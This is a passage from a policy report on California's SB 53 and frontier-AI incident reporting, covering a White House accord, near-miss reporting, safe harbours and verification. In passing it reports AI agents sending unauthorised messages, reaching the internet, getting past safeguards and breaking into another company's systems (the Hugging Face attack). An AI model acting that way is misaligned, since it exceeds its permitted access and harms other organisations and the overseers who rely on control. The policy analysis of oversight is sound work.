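On 29 September 2026, the day before Bonta announced his subpoena, President Trump and six executives signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. CBS News lists the executives as OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The list includes no one from Amazon or Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

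The accord is, in its own words, a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". Its signatories voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". That phrase covers only how a company runs itself, so a company could have excellent controls and still tell nobody about the incidents they detect. The phrase is also vaguer than many of the promises developers made to the White House in 2023, which researchers struggled to audit.

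The accord could lead to disclosure indirectly, because it also provides for an external auditor at each company. An auditor who finds an unreported incident gives managers a reason to disclose it before someone else does. The accord sets no penalty for those who refuse, and the White House did not add one when it later declared reporting a national security duty.

### Whether near misses should be reportable

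The summer's incidents sharpened the disagreement between GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum over whether the law should cover near misses. GovAI recommended in September that near misses be reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use, and that governments pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. The Forum prefers voluntary channels because it worries about the volume of reports and thinks companies may share less with each other if sharing could trigger a legal duty.

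California's experience does not support the worry about volume, because its law is so narrow that even the most serious known breach did not qualify. The public record gives a rough idea of how many reports a wider duty might produce. Manifold Security's ledger listed 59 harmful agent actions by the end of October. If there were ten near misses for each, that would make 590 reports. O'Brien and colleagues thought a coordinating office with 15 staff could process up to 1,000 a year.

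The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, and a careless definition could produce far more reports. OpenAI's representative told the August hearing that its investigation had to work through billions of agent actions. If every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden address counted as a near miss, and one action in a million was such an attempt, a single company would file 1,000 reports for every billion actions. The Forum is therefore right to insist on precise definitions. A law could count only cases in which an agent got past at least one safeguard before a later one stopped it, or acted outside its environment without causing harm.

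There is less evidence on whether a duty to report would discourage sharing, because no law with penalties yet requires frontier developers to report near misses. Voluntary sharing, however, has been fairly tested. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised messages and internet access, the kind of early warning that the Forum wants companies to share voluntarily. There is no public sign that OpenAI passed this warning on to the other members.

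A law covering near misses might have worked better. Under a 15-day limit like California's, a report on the May activity would have been due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages meant, so they might not have recognised the activity as reportable, in which case a safe harbour would not have helped. A duty to report would have worked only if OpenAI had trained its staff to pass on such findings, and a company facing fines has more reason to do that.

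At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan gave the Forum's side some support by saying that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53. But this reflects how little SB 53 requires. Many of the disclosures also followed pressure from victims, journalists or a rival's announcement. A near miss usually creates less of this pressure because it has no victim and leaves nothing for a journalist to find.

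A safe harbour also matters most for near misses. Suppose that reporting one exposes a developer to $2 million in legal costs, and that the authorities would otherwise discover one in ten. With a maximum fine of $1 million, staying silent has an expected cost of only $100,000, so the developer doesn't report. It would report if a safe harbour cut the cost of doing so to $50,000. Without a safe harbour, the fine would have to exceed $20 million to have the same effect. GovAI's two proposals therefore depend on each other, since developers could easily evade a duty to report if they weren't protected, and would have no reason to spend even the $50,000 if they had no duty.

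SB 53's reporting section exempts reports from public-records requests but gives companies no immunity for what the reports contain. The office can pass a report to other state agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. After the November lawsuit, a developer's lawyers would certainly notice the legal risk. A trial safe harbour could have the same limit as the FAA's waiver for pilots, which does not cover accidents. It would then protect a developer that reported the May activity, but not one whose agents had already broken into another company.

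The Forum also warns that tight deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer first send a simple notice, then give a full account once it has dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. This would remove most of the burden without letting companies choose whether to report near misses.

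The Forum's members may no longer agree with everything it said in May. OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53 after the brief, though not necessarily for a duty to report near misses. At the hearing, Anthropic's Guru asked whether the computing threshold should be lower, because less capable models were also doing dangerous things. She cautioned that she worked on the technical side and did not follow all of the company's policy work.

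### Trust but verify

The case for SB 53 is that governments do not yet know enough about AI to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains how the law is supposed to deal with this. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government the power to check what they say. The evidence can then inform stricter rules if they prove necessary. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

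Ziosi and coauthors have close connections to both the people who will apply the law and the companies it covers. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has gone to OpenAI. They therefore know the practical difficulties well, but may also be inclined to think the approach can succeed. They call SB 53 a first step, and want California to build its capacity to assess models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

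In the first year of SB 53, California mostly trusted companies' disclosures without verifying them. Companies published the frameworks and system cards the law requires, but the amendments had removed the independent audits that would have tested them. The state did not learn of the summer's breaches through mandatory reports, and the closest it came to verification was a subpoena after a public scandal. Because verification has hardly been tried, the first year does not refute an approach that combines it with trust. But it does suggest that a disclosure law without regular outside checks leaves officials almost as dependent on a company's goodwill as they were before.

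Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the department has to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which kept the Hugging Face breach out of the state's reporting system.
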